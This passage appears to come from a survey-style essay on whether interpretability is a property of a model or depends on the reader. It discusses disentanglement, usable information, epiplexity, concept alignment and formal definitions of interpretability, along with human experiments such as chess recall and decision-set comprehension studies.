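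Romano, Sigman and Figueira (2013), in *LT^2C^2*, tried to build a description language that was more like a person. They note that the first forty binary digits of π after the point look random to people, although a short program produces them. So they designed a deliberately weak language around operations that people find natural, such as printing and repeating. Measured in this language, sequences of zeros and ones from people trying to be random were less complex than those from a computer's random number generator, and the human sequences became less complex over time, apparently from fatigue. A version of the language fitted to part of one person's output also predicted the rest of it better than an average version did. The experiment tested how people produce sequences, not how they read them, so it is only indirect evidence about interpretability. Still, to make description length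 match human pattern-finding, Romano and colleagues had to write an explicit model of a person, and they suppose that each person has a different one.

### Width and height, or size and elongation

Another structural candidate is disentanglement. A representation is disentangled if each of its variables carries information about at most one of the factors that produced the data. For example, a network that processes pictures of rectangles might have one variable for width and another for height. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) describes the intuition as one factor changing one variable, and notes that no formal definition is widely accepted. Researchers have hoped that disentangled representations would be interpretable, and that networks could learn them from unlabelled data.

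Suppose the widths and heights of some rectangles vary independently. Let g1 be how far a rectangle's width is from the average, measured in standard deviations, and let g2 be the same for its height. Suppose both follow the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution. Someone could describe the same rectangles with two other numbers:

size: s = (g1 + g2)/√2

elongation: e = (g1 − g2)/√2

This loses nothing, because g1 = (s + e)/√2 and g2 = (s − e)/√2. The new numbers also have the same spread as the old ones and no covariance:

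Var(s) = (1 + 1)/2 = 1

Var(e) = (1 + 1)/2 = 1

Cov(s, e) = (1 − 1)/2 = 0

For jointly Gaussian variables such as these, zero covariance implies independence. Size and elongation are therefore independent Gaussian factors, just as width and height are. A program that draws rectangles from random values of s and e produces the same pictures with the same probabilities as one that draws them from g1 and g2.

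A network with one variable for s and one for e is perfectly disentangled if the factors are size and elongation. It is completely entangled if they are width and height, because increasing the width by one standard deviation raises both s and e by 1/√2, or about 0.71. We cannot tell from the pictures, however many we have, which pair is right. A carpenter cutting boards would want width and height, while someone choosing picture frames might prefer size and elongation.

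Locatello and colleagues proved that this problem is general. For any two or more independent factors, written together as z, there are infinitely many reversible functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, but every entry of f(z) depends on every entry of z. Either z or f(z) could have generated the data. A method that uses only the data cannot distinguish between them, so whatever it learns is entangled with at least one of them.

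For Gaussian factors the function can be a simple rotation, as in the rectangle example. The theorem by Locatello and colleagues also covers distributions for which a rotation does not work. If width and height are spread evenly between two limits, the possible rectangles fill a square on a graph, and rotating it gives a diamond. Size and elongation are then no longer independent, since the largest possible rectangle must have an elongation of zero. More complicated functions can still mix the factors without changing the distribution. A classical result in statistics is that a researcher can rule those functions out and recover the factors by adding the assumption that the data are weighted sums of independent, non-Gaussian factors.

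*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) says that people can help a method find the intended factors by labeling them, giving indirect hints about them, or building suitable assumptions into the method. It adds that the theorem covers arbitrary data and ignores the structure real data may have, so a method may still find the intended factors in practice.

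Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image data sets and scored them with six measures of disentanglement. The random starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels for the true factors. All but one of the measures agreed with each other, strongly on some data sets and only mildly on others. Every measure compares a network's variables with a list of factors that someone has written down, so the scores depend on what that person regarded as a factor.

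A defender of the property view can reply that disentanglement is sometimes an objective property. If a factory machine has one dial for the width of the rectangles it makes and another for their height, then width and height are the real causes, whoever looks at the rectangles, and an engineer can confirm this by turning a dial. This is true, but it doesn't make the variables readable to someone who thinks in sizes and shapes. Disentanglement also provably does not guarantee concept alignment, in which a name means the same thing to the machine and the person.

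### Information that a receiver can use

Claude Shannon's information theory measures how far knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Like Kolmogorov complexity, it sets no limit on computing power. An encrypted letter contains as much Shannon information about an enemy's plans as the same letter in plain text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced the unlimited reader with a set V of permitted predictors, which they call a predictive family. For a predictor f, let f[x](y) be the probability it gives to the outcome y after seeing x, and let ∅ stand for seeing nothing. The remaining uncertainty is the average penalty that the best predictor in V can achieve:

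H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[ −log₂ f[x](y) ]

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

Here "inf" means the lowest value the predictors can reach or approach, and E is the average over cases. The second quantity is the usable information, which equals Shannon information if V contains every possible predictor.

Suppose two switches control a staircase light, which is on when exactly one of them is up. Let a and b be 1 for a switch that is up and 0 for one that is down, let fair coins set both, and let Y be 1 when the light is on and 0 when it is off. Y is the exclusive-or of a and b. Someone who cannot see the switches has 1 bit of uncertainty about the light, while someone who sees both and can calculate anything has none, so the Shannon information the switches provide about the light is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

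A linear predictor works from a weighted sum, c + w₁a + w₂b, and gives the light a higher probability of being on when the sum is higher. Its scores for the four equally likely cases are:

| Switches | Light | Score |
|---|---|---|
| both down | off | c |
| only a up | on | c + w₁ |
| only b up | on | c + w₂ |
| both up | off | c + w₁ + w₂ |

The two "on" scores add up to 2c + w₁ + w₂, and so do the two "off" scores, so no choice of weights gives the "on" cases a higher average score. A confident wrong prediction raises the loss more than an equally confident right one lowers it, so the loss is lowest when the predictor assigns a probability of one half to every case. That loss is 1 bit, which leaves 1 − 1 = 0 bits of usable information.

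A predictor that can also multiply the inputs can use the formula Y = a + b − 2ab, which is correct in all four cases, so its uncertainty falls to 0 and its usable information is 1 bit. Listing the product ab beside the two switch positions would give the linear predictor the same result. As *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, a computed feature like this adds no new information but can make existing information more usable. In Larkin and Simon's terms, the lists with and without the product are informationally but not computationally equivalent.

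Usable information is a relational measure, because V describes a receiver. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls it an observer-relative generalisation of Shannon's measure, and *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) stresses that the amount depends on both the representation and the predictive model. It can look like a property of the representation alone when everyone uses the same V out of habit, such as linear predictors because they are quick to train. To apply the formula to a loan applicant, someone would have to specify which predictions she can make from the bank's letter, and this would be an explicit model of her.

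The receiver would also be idealised, because the formula assumes that she has already found the best predictor in V. An applicant reading her first rejection letter has had no practice. A related measure, pointwise V-information, applies to single cases. It is negative when the predictor would have done better on that case by ignoring the input.

### Observers with limited time

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, combine the two approaches by measuring description length for an observer with limited computing time. For data X and a time limit T, they look for the program P that gives the shortest total description while running within the limit. The total has two parts:

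|P| + E[ log₂ 1/P(X) ]

The length of the best program is the *epiplexity* of the data, the structure a time-bounded observer can learn from it. The other part is the *time-bounded entropy*, which is what remains unpredictable to that observer. A string of alternating zeros and ones is low in both. Coin tosses have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign every outcome the same probability.

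These two measures also handle the pseudo-random number generator, which is an awkward case for plain description length. Suppose a generator stretches a random starting number of k bits into n bits. The Shannon entropy of the output is only k bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer limited to polynomial time (roughly, calculations that stay practical as inputs grow), the entropy is close to the full n bits and the epiplexity is nearly constant, so the output is noise to that observer. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which is a standard but unproven assumption in cryptography.

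Finzi and colleagues make information depend on the observer, but they describe the observer by little more than a time limit. They still fix one reference machine, so the earlier problem of the constant remains, and two observers with the same time limit count as identical. Yet a physicist and a loan applicant who think equally fast may learn very different amounts from the same equation. The definitions can accommodate this difference, because Finzi and colleagues also define epiplexity relative to a given string or an existing model, which could stand for what someone already knows. They mention this possibility but do not focus on it. High epiplexity also means only that there is a lot to learn from the data, which may still be hard to understand.

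### A definition for language models

Guide Labs, a company that trains language models, has proposed a definition of interpretability that refers explicitly to people in one place. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) define a concept as a variable that the model computes with, paired with a "semantic card" for people to read. The card has a short label, a one-sentence description and some characteristic words. The paper calls a model inherently interpretable if its training procedure produces models that meet five conditions on attributions, which are accounts of how much each variable contributed to an output.

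| Condition | Requirement | Needed to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variables take part in computing the output | The model |
| Agreement | The attribution predicts the effect of an intervention to within a set tolerance | The model |
| Validity | Training prepared the model for such interventions | The model and its training |
| Interpretation | Each card gives a human-valid description of its variable | The model and a reader |
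| Coverage | The variables account for at least a set fraction of the prediction | The model |

The company's own model, Steerling-8B, meets the agreement condition for concepts by design. Just before the output, it rewrites its internal state as a sum of known concepts, unknown concepts and a remainder. The score of each possible next word is then the exact sum of their contributions. If the word "goal" has a score of 5.0 and the concept "football" contributes 3.2, removing only that contribution lowers the score to 1.8.

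Suppose someone shuffles the cards, so that the variable for football carries the card for ballot counting. The sum is still exact, and nativeness, agreement, validity and coverage still hold. Only the interpretation condition fails. The unknown concepts show the same thing without any shuffling, since their contributions are just as exact although no prepared label describes them. Madsen and colleagues recognise this distinction and give the example of a variable that encodes sports together with hidden information about gender, while its card mentions only sports. The attribution correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the variable, but the card misleads its reader.

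The map from variables to cards therefore brings in a receiver. Madsen and colleagues say that a domain expert, given enough context, should be able to tell whether a concept is present in a text. This expert is the kind of standard receiver that the dispositional account needs, but the standard is demanding. One of their example concepts is dropout regularisation in recurrent networks, a technique for training neural networks, and a card naming it would mean nothing to most loan applicants.

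They tested 100 concepts from their library of more than 33,000 on nine annotators, who saw lists of words that were unusually common in the texts assigned to each concept and tried to name what the words had in common. The annotators judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55 percent of responses, and found them incoherent or noisy in 17 percent. Eight annotators then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing who had written them. Names written by a language model averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other annotators 3.50, and names taken from similar but different concepts 2.72 or less.

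The result is encouraging for the labels, though it comes from the company that built the model. It also concerns word lists from the training texts. Madsen and colleagues use a language model as judge for the separate question of whether a variable inside the trained model encodes what its card states. The study has too few annotators to show much about how the cards would work for readers with different backgrounds.

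### What structural measures do well

These measures take less work than studies with readers. Locatello and colleagues scored more than 12,000 models, and testing each with a panel of twenty people would have taken over 240,000 sessions. The measures are also reproducible, since two laboratories that choose the same machine or the same V can check each other's figures. Xu and colleagues prove that one can estimate usable information reliably from a sample if V is not too complex. The error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so four times as many examples halve it. Shannon information, by contrast, is notoriously hard to estimate for data with many variables. Xu and colleagues regard having to state V openly as an advantage, and it is, because a critic can then dispute the choice.

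Some structural results hold for every receiver. If X and Y are statistically independent, the usable information is zero for every V. A bank that finds that its chart is independent of its decisions does not need to test the chart on anyone, because no reader could learn about the decisions from it.

For other representations, structure may be enough when the receivers are alike. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* argues that natural machines with short interpreters for one another assign nearly the same complexity to any string. If two readers' complexities for any string differ by at most C = 10 bits, then any two explanations whose lengths differ by more than 20 bits rank in the same order for both. A measure that suits one reader would then suit the other, but only experiments can establish whether a structural count such as sparsity (the number of parts active at once)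 predicts what people find easy to understand. The theorem guarantees that C exists but does not give its value for any two people. For applicants who know very different amounts about credit, C could easily exceed the length of the bank's letter.

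## Formal definitions that include the receiver

*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) treats interpretability as a machine's ability to communicate with a specific person, and its formulas include a symbol for that person's concepts. For example, whether a rectangle's factors are width and height or size and elongation depends on who is looking at it, and no number of pictures can settle the question. Similarly, an explanation of a diagnosis may need the word "intraepithelial" if it is for a doctor, but the word means little to most patients.

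### Names and knobs

In this framework, factors G in the world cause an observation X, such as a photograph of an apple. The machine turns X into its own variables M. A person looks at the same photograph, turns it into her own concepts H, such as colour and shape, and names them.

factors G → observation X → machine's variables M

factors G → observation X → person's concepts H

H can be very different from G. The factors that make an apple look ripe include biological processes that few people know about, while most people can see that the apple is red. A colour-blind person may miss a difference in wavelength that helped cause the picture.

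The person and the machine can communicate if she can transfer the names of her concepts from H to M without changing what they mean, a condition called concept alignment. Marconato and colleagues explain it with an imaginary test in which the person has a knob for each of her concepts and a screen showing the machine's variables. She turns the colour knob, which changes only the apple's colour. If only the seventh variable moves, she calls it "colour". Such knobs don't exist, so in practice someone collects or makes pictures labelled with the person's concepts, feeds them to the machine and looks for variables that match the labels. This is easy for an apple's colour but hard for a loan applicant's reliability.

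For the test to work, each machine variable M_j that she is supposed to understand must depend on a single concept H_i, apart from some random noise N_j:

M_j = μ_j(H_i, N_j)

This relationship has to meet two conditions:

- No mixing: as long as H_i stays the same, M_j does not change, whatever happens to the other concepts and factors.
- Monotonic map: as H_i increases, M_j on average always rises or always falls.

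Several variables may share a concept. For example, a machine can store temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, because the person can trace both variables back to the same knob.

Marconato and colleagues proved that the no-mixing condition is equivalent to disentanglement, in which each variable carries information about at most one factor. Disentanglement is therefore only half of what concept alignment requires, and it now depends on the person's concepts. If a machine describes rectangles by size and elongation, a picture framer who thinks in those terms can name both variables, but a carpenter who thinks in widths and heights can name neither, because changing the width changes both.

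A machine can also mix concepts after training on a person's labels. In one example, a machine learns the shape and size of small white figures from fully labelled pictures in which the figure is always in the centre. When the figures later move towards the corners, another program can use the shape and size variables to predict which corner a figure is near with better than random accuracy, because information about position has leaked into those variables. Someone who reads the "size" variable cannot tell that this has happened, and checking how well it matches the size labels may not reveal it. Marconato and colleagues prove that aligned variables cannot leak in this way.

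### One temperature, two codes

A numerical example illustrates the monotonic condition. Suppose a person thinks of temperature in degrees Celsius, and two machines each store it in a single variable.

| Temperature | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 68 |
| 10 | 50 | 32 |
| 20 | 68 | 86 |
| 30 | 86 | 50 |

Both variables respond only to temperature, so both machines are perfectly disentangled. Neither loses any information, since each assigns a different number to each of the four temperatures. If the temperatures are equally likely, each code carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

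Machine A uses Fahrenheit. Each time the person turns the knob up ten degrees, the reading rises by 18, so after seeing 32, 50 and 68 she can predict 86. She can also work out that a reading of 77 would mean 25 degrees. Over the same steps, Machine B's reading falls by 36, rises by 54 and falls by 36. After seeing 68, 32 and 86, she has no reason to expect 50, and she couldn't work out what a reading of 77 would mean.

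Marconato and colleagues suggest measuring this difference by checking whether pairs of values that are further apart for the person are also further apart for the machine. They use a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and −1 when they have opposite orders. For the six pairs of temperatures in the table, the correlation is 1 for machine A and −0.9 for machine B, because machine B tends to give similar temperatures very different numbers.

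A monotonic map can still be hard to follow. A machine that encoded the four temperatures as 32, 33, 85 and 86 would meet both conditions, but nobody who had seen the first two readings would expect the third. A map that isn't monotonic can also be usable. With only four temperatures, a person could look up machine B's readings in a table, though this would become tedious with four hundred. Monotonicity therefore only approximates what people can anticipate. Marconato and colleagues describe it as a conservative choice and add that some applications may need a stricter condition.

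### Concepts that belong together

The no-mixing condition can also be too strict. Suppose a sailor thinks of a ship's position as a distance east and a distance north, while the radar gives a distance and a direction. Each radar reading depends on both the east and north distances, so it mixes two of the sailor's concepts, but a trained navigator can convert between the two systems.

For such cases, Marconato and colleagues group concepts into blocks. East and north together form the position block. The machine may mix concepts within a block but not across blocks. The map must be invertible and simulatable instead of monotonic. A map is simulatable if a person can work out its result in her head or on paper in a reasonable time.

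This condition depends on facts about people that the mathematics does not supply. Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear in advance which maps are simulatable, because this depends on a person's knowledge and cognitive limits. They suggest user studies to find out. They also treat which concepts can share a block as a question for psychology. A machine that mixed the shape of a nose with the colour of the sky would probably confuse people, even if they could calculate one from the other.

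Concepts can also cause one another. Heating a piece of metal changes its colour, so turning the temperature knob also changes the machine's colour variable. The person expects this, and would doubt that a variable meant temperature if changing it never changed the colour. She can still tell the two apart by painting the metal, which changes only the colour variable.

The knob test only works in one direction, from the person's concepts to the machine's variables. Suppose the person raises the machine's temperature variable directly and expects its colour variable to change. If the machine has no internal link from temperature to colour, the colour variable stays where it was, and her prediction is wrong even though she named both variables correctly. To control a machine through its concepts, a person therefore needs those concepts to affect one another as she expects, as well as to have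 matching names.

### Whether alignment is necessary or sufficient

Marconato and colleagues say that perfect concept alignment is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for interpretability. It is not sufficient because a person can still misread an explanation through inattention, confusion or too much information. For example, a rejected loan applicant might understand the name of each of the three hundred factors listed in the bank's letter and still not learn why the bank rejected her. Marconato and colleagues consider how information is presented about as important as its content, but their framework does not cover presentation.

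Alignment doesn't have to be perfect, because small differences in meaning rarely matter and people often communicate well without fully agreeing on what their words mean. It also only has to cover the concepts and values that appear in the messages. If a machine sorts apples and its explanations refer to their colour, its concept of red has to match the person's, but its concept of blue doesn't.

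They are therefore claiming that poor alignment can severely hamper communication, which is plausible. How much misalignment is acceptable depends on the application. A small disagreement about the meaning of "ripe" wastes a few of a greengrocer's apples, while an equally small one about "malignant" could lead to a patient's death.

### Two routes to the same answer

Someone can know what every variable means and still be unable to follow what a machine does with them. *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, by Barbiero and colleagues, therefore defines interpretability by comparing the machine's reasoning with the person's. Let m be the function the machine computes, h the person's own reasoning, and τ a translation from the machine's terms into hers. The function m is interpretable to her if, for every input x:

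τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x))

The definition compares two routes to an answer. In the first, the machine computes the answer and someone translates it for a person. In the second, someone translates the input and she works out the answer herself. The function is interpretable to her if both routes give the same answer for every input, and partially interpretable if they do so for some inputs.

The paper's example uses coloured digits that are either zero or one. The machine receives two numbers, 0 and 0, and returns 1, which translates to "even". The inputs translate to "not a one" and "not red". From these the person concludes that the digit is a zero and therefore even, which matches the translated output.

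Barbiero and colleagues took inspiration from Tarski, Mostowski and Robinson's 1953 definition in logic. Under it, one theory is interpretable in another if some translation turns every theorem of the first into a theorem of the second. Interpretability in this sense is also a relation, but it doesn't involve a person.

The two-route definition has the advantage of not needing a theory of understanding, because it requires only that the person and the machine reach the same results. But they can do so for different reasons. Suppose a bank lends to anyone who has a steady job and no unpaid debts, and the translation swaps the names of those two conditions. The routes still agree for every applicant, because the rule requires both conditions, in either order. But with the names swapped, the bank tells an applicant who has a job and unpaid debts that she needs to find a job.

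*Foundations of Interpretable Models* acknowledges this problem with an example in which the words for "one" and "zero" have swapped meanings, and concludes that choosing the right translation takes additional information. The knob test provides such information. Changing only the applicant's debts moves the variable called "job", which shows that its name is wrong. So the two definitions complement each other, since the knob test checks what the variables mean and the two-route test checks what follows from them.

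### How many cases there are to check

The two-route definition covers every possible input, and there are usually far too many to check. A picture of 10 × 10 pixels, each black or white, has 100 binary inputs and therefore

2^100 ≈ 1.3 × 10^30

possible versions. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years, and it would also need the person's answer to each one.

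Concepts can make the task much smaller. Suppose the machine reduces the picture to eight yes-or-no concepts, such as "round" and "has a stem", and bases its answer only on those. A person then has 2^8 = 256 combinations to check, which would take about 43 minutes at ten seconds each. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* argues that this works if the concepts preserve all the information relevant to the answer and the translation is sound, meaning that the machine and the person apply each concept to the same objects.

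Much of the difficulty is now in the second requirement. Whether the machine's "round" covers the same pictures as the person's is again a question about 2^100 pictures, and anyone who checks only the 256 combinations is assuming that it does.

In practice, people check only a sample of pictures. If the two routes agree on 3,000 randomly chosen pictures, one can be 95 percent confident that they disagree on fewer than one in a thousand pictures of the same kind. This is good enough for many purposes, but it gives no assurance about unusual pictures, which may be the ones people most need explained.

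### A definition that every function satisfies

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* points out that any function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable translation and a suitable reasoner. The paper treats this as grounds for hope, but a definition that every function satisfies does not distinguish an interpretable model from an opaque one.

The definition is easy to satisfy in ways that help nobody. If h is an exact copy of any neural network and the translation leaves everything unchanged, the two routes always agree, so the network is interpretable to its copy. Alternatively, the translation could turn each picture directly into the network's answer, which h only has to repeat. The paper adds that not every user can easily understand every interpretable function, but then "interpretable" no longer means what a loan applicant or a regulator wants it to mean.

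*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), which has the same lead author, provides an answer by limiting what the user can do. Its "bounded formal user" has a fixed vocabulary, a way of judging how well each word applies to an object, and limited time or computing power. For example, this user might rate an object 0.9 for "round" and 0.3 for "small", and therefore 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 for "small and round". A model is interpretable to this user if each concept means the same thing in the model as it does to the user, the output depends only on those shared concepts, and the model combines them only in ways the user can reason about. Nobody can use a rule that joins a thousand conditions with "and", even though its meaning is clear.

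These conditions rule out both tricks. A person cannot carry out the computations of a copied network, and a translation that hides the network's work now counts only if it uses her words as she does.

Agreement on meaning again depends on the direction of change. If a change to an object makes the user consider it larger, the model's score for "size" must also rise. Machine A's temperature code passes this test and machine B's fails. A code that ran 86, 68, 50, 32 always falls, so it meets Marconato and colleagues' monotonic condition, but it would also fail this test if the machine labelled it "temperature".

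The limit on reasoning also has a mathematical form. Suppose the user can only reason about straight-line relationships. A continuous function f of a concept c is a straight line exactly when its value at every point is the average of its values at equal distances on either side:

f(c) = ½ [ f(c + δ) + f(c − δ) ]

For f(c) = 2c at c = 3 with δ = 1, the average of f(4) and f(2) is (8 + 4)/2 = 6, which equals f(3). For f(c) = c², the average is (16 + 4)/2 = 10, but f(3) = 9, so the squared function is too complicated for this user.

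The formula can express many such limits, but it doesn't show which applies to a given person. A straight-line rule with forty factors passes the test above, as does a rule with four. Someone has to decide that forty is too many and add a condition that excludes it.

The three conditions also allow one kind of trivial explanation. A model might have a single concept, "creditworthy", that ranks applicants exactly as a particular loan officer would, and approve those above a certain score. It would meet all three conditions for that officer. She could predict its decisions, but if she asked why it turned someone down, the only answer would be that the person is not creditworthy.

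The limit on reasoning is an obstacle for large models. *The Standard Interpretable Model* examined Steerling-8B, a language model with more than 33,000 labelled concepts. The state from which it predicts the next word depended almost entirely on about 500 of them, which is still too many for a person to inspect directly, according to the paper. When the researchers switched off all but the sixteen most active concepts, the state depended on exactly those sixteen, but the predictions got worse. The researchers didn't test either version with people, so the experiment doesn't show how many concepts a person can handle.

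### Who H and h stand for

Marconato and colleagues describe their framework as explicitly modelling the person. But if a model of a person has to describe what she knows, perceives and can compute, H specifies very little. The formulas assume that she has a list of named concepts and can tell when a number rises or falls. Those assumptions may hold for almost everyone, and a bank cannot learn from them whether a particular applicant's list includes "credit utilisation". The symbol h in the two-route definition is even less specific, since it can be any function. Both symbols are placeholders, and whether the definition requires a model of the receiver depends on what someone puts in them.

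The receiver in a formal definition can be an actual person. She watches the screen while someone changes the pictures, or she predicts the machine's answers and someone checks her predictions. Nobody has to describe her, but this takes her time, and the results apply only to her and the cases she saw.

A set of labels is easier to obtain than a model of the receiver and can substitute for one. *The Standard Interpretable Model* assumes that nobody has direct access to a person's concepts, so it works from scores people have given to example objects. These scores only sparsely describe what those people perceive, and they may not fit anyone else. Marconato and colleagues warn that labels from online collections or language models cannot guarantee alignment with a specific person. They also criticise their own earlier system, GlanceNets, for aligning its variables with the factors behind the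 data instead of with human concepts.

Some experiments involve no people. *The Standard Interpretable Model* tested whether three models that process both images and text could tell which of two pictures of a handwritten digit was redder. The pictures showed the digit in increasingly strong shades of red, and the known intensity of the colour determined the correct order. The models mostly disagreed with one another and departed substantially from that order. Two of them sometimes changed their answer when the pictures swapped sides.

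Those inconsistent answers are a failure for any receiver, because a model that contradicts itself cannot match anyone's consistent ranking. The other errors count only for people who rank redness in the same order as the measured intensity. Most people probably do for shades of one colour, but a colour-blind person might not. For a concept such as "risky", there is no measured intensity to use in place of a person's own ranking.

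*The Standard Interpretable Model* allows h to be an expert, a group, an idealised user or another AI system. Once someone has specified the user's concepts and limits, the paper's definition makes it possible to calculate whether a model is interpretable to that user, without a study with people. Choosing what to specify does depend on people, and the paper recommends user studies or similar evidence for those choices. If a bank assumes that its applicants can follow a rule with ten factors when they can follow only three, its model will pass every formal check, but the applicants still won't understand its decisions.

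## Experiments in which different people read the same representation

A bank that wants to know whether its applicants can follow a rule with ten factors has to show the rule to some of them. If it shows the same rule to several kinds of people, it can also learn how much the result depends on the reader. Psychologists have run experiments like this for decades, and researchers in explainable AI (XAI), the field that designs explanations of machine decisions, have run them more recently.

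People who read the same chart can differ in at least four ways: perception, vocabulary, background knowledge and purpose. Suppose the bank's chart uses red bars for factors that lowered an applicant's score and green bars for factors that raised it. A colour-blind applicant may be unable to tell the bars apart. Another applicant may see the colours but not know what "credit utilisation" means. A third may know the term but not realise that the chart describes only her present score and does not predict what would happen if she changed something. An auditor may look for something in the chart that no applicant cares about. An experiment that compares engineers with customers usually varies several of these at once, so it cannot show which of them caused a gap between the groups.

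### Real and scrambled chess boards

In *Perception in Chess*, William Chase and Herbert Simon (1973) compared a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each player looked at a chess position for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it from memory. When the position came from the middle of a real game and had about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly after one look, the amateur about 8 and the beginner about 4. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, all three players placed only a few correctly, and the master did no better than the others.

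A better memory or sharper eyes would also have helped the master with the scrambled boards, so his lead on the real positions must have come from something only they contain, namely arrangements that recur from game to game. Chase and Simon concluded that he recognised familiar groups of pieces, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and remembered each group as a single item. The timing fitted this account, since players tended to put down several related pieces in quick succession and then pause, and the master's groups were larger.

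The experiment comes close to isolating the effect of vocabulary, if a vocabulary can include patterns as well as words. The chess master has short descriptions for positions that arise in real games, but they don't help him with a random board. How much a player can take in at a glance therefore depends on the combination of player and position, and a ranking of players or boards alone would not have predicted the results.

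Three players is a very small sample, and recalling a position is not the same as understanding it. Expertise is also less cleanly separated from general memory than it first appeared. Fernand Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of Rapidly Presented Random Chess Positions Is a Function of Skill*, reviewed later experiments and found that strong players usually keep some advantage on scrambled boards, though a much smaller one than on real boards. They probably keep it because a few familiar patterns turn up by chance on scrambled boards.

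### A child who had hardly seen a picture

The claim that some diagrams are interpretable to nearly every sighted person would be much weaker if reading any picture took years of training, as reading chess patterns does. In *Pictorial Recognition as an Unlearned Ability*, Julian Hochberg and Virginia Brooks (1962) tested whether recognising a drawing takes any training at all. They studied one child who saw almost no pictures until he was 19 months old. He learned the names of things from toys and other solid objects, and nobody taught him that a picture stands for anything. When Hochberg and Brooks then showed him line drawings and photographs of familiar objects, he named most of them correctly.

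The result suggests that a child can understand an outline drawing using abilities the child already has from looking at things, rather than a learned code, even though the drawing has few of the object's colours, textures and shadows. Since the child knew both the objects and their names, the experiment separates the effect of training with pictures from that of vocabulary, and shows that this kind of picture needs very little training.

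The evidence comes from a single child, and his parents could not keep every picture, such as those on labels and billboards, out of his sight. It also covers only drawings that look like what they represent. The bank's chart does not look like a credit history, and readers have to learn the convention that a bar's length stands for a number of points. Hochberg and Brooks's result therefore supports the intermediate view for outline drawings of familiar objects, but it does not extend to most of the charts and rules that people use to explain machines.

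### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

Even when readers have to learn a convention, the same features of an explanation might make it hard for all of them. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, looked for such features in decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules. They ran six online experiments with 150 people each. They excluded people who failed the practice questions and a few who took more than five minutes over one answer, leaving 367 participants.

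The participants read rules that a machine had supposedly learned about aliens. The rules recommended meals in three experiments and medicines in the other three. One rule might state which foods suit an alien that is calm, or one that is nodding while the sun shines. Lage and colleagues deliberately removed differences in vocabulary and background knowledge by choosing aliens, which nobody knows anything about, and by supplying a dictionary that listed, for example, which foods counted as grains.

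They then varied the rules. Some lists were longer, some repeated the same conditions more often, and some introduced new concepts, which were combinations of conditions that recurred in several rules. The table shows roughly how many more seconds people took to answer correctly with each change.

| Addition | Medicines | Meals |
|---|---|---|
| One more new concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| One more item in each rule's conclusion | 2.4 | 1.6 |
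| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Going from one new concept to five thus added about 24 seconds (4 × 6), while going from two lines to ten added only about 9 (8 × 1.1). The effect of repetition was too small to distinguish from chance, although Lage and colleagues point out that designers of decision sets have worked on avoiding it. A structural measure that only counts symbols misses these differences because it treats all the additions alike.

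Lage and colleagues were surprised that participants were 8 to 13 seconds faster when a recurring combination was written out in full each time than when it had a name and a separate definition. The chess master gains from treating a group of pieces as one item, but he already knows the group. The participants were new to each alien concept and had to look up what its name meant. Lage and colleagues suggest that familiarity may matter here, though they did not test it. If it does, naming a concept would help some receivers and hinder others, and no measure of the text alone could distinguish them.

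The participants also did three tasks with each kind of rule: predicting what the machine would recommend, checking a recommendation, and working out whether changing one fact about the alien would affect whether a recommendation was right. In the experiments on length, the last task took 14 to 21 seconds longer than prediction, and people made more mistakes on it. Because the same people did all three tasks, this comparison isolates the effect of purpose better than comparing engineers with customers would. But much the same kinds of complexity slowed people down in each task.

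Lage and colleagues subtracted each participant's own average before comparing response times, so their analysis could not show that readers are alike in what they find difficult. After the subtraction, someone who took 30 seconds for a short list and 40 for a long one counted the same as someone who took 90 and 100. This is the right procedure for studying the rules, but it removes most of the evidence of how much people differ. The resulting trend is an average over people who had all passed the practice questions, more than nine in ten of whom lived in the United States or Canada. A designer could use it as a simple model of an average reader when deciding what to shorten first.

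### Whether personal traits predict understanding

*User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) tested whether designers could use common traits to tailor explanations to each reader instead of designing for an average one. In the study, 149 people from English-speaking countries spent 20 minutes checking internet comments that a program had classified as toxic or non-toxic. For each comment, the program highlighted the ten words that had most affected its classification and showed their weights as bars. Everyone saw the comments in the same order.

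Before the task, participants reported their age, gender and experience with AI, and completed a ten-item personality questionnaire. Afterwards they rated their trust in the program and how well they understood it. They also took a 15-point test on how the program worked, including questions about what it would predict from particular words.

None of the statistical models reliably predicted how much people engaged with the explanations or how far they trusted the program. Age was slightly related to how well people thought they understood it, in only one of the analyses. For actual understanding, as measured by the test, two traits mattered. Older participants scored lower, by about 0.055 points per year once personality was taken into account, so that a gap of 40 years went with a difference of

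40 × 0.055 = 2.2 points out of 15.

People who scored higher on openness to new experience also did slightly worse. Nimmo and colleagues are wary of this result because the short questionnaire measures openness poorly. The result is also statistically weaker than the one for age. A strict correction for testing eight traits lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.006, so the result for age remains significant (p = 0.005) but the result for openness does not (p = 0.026).

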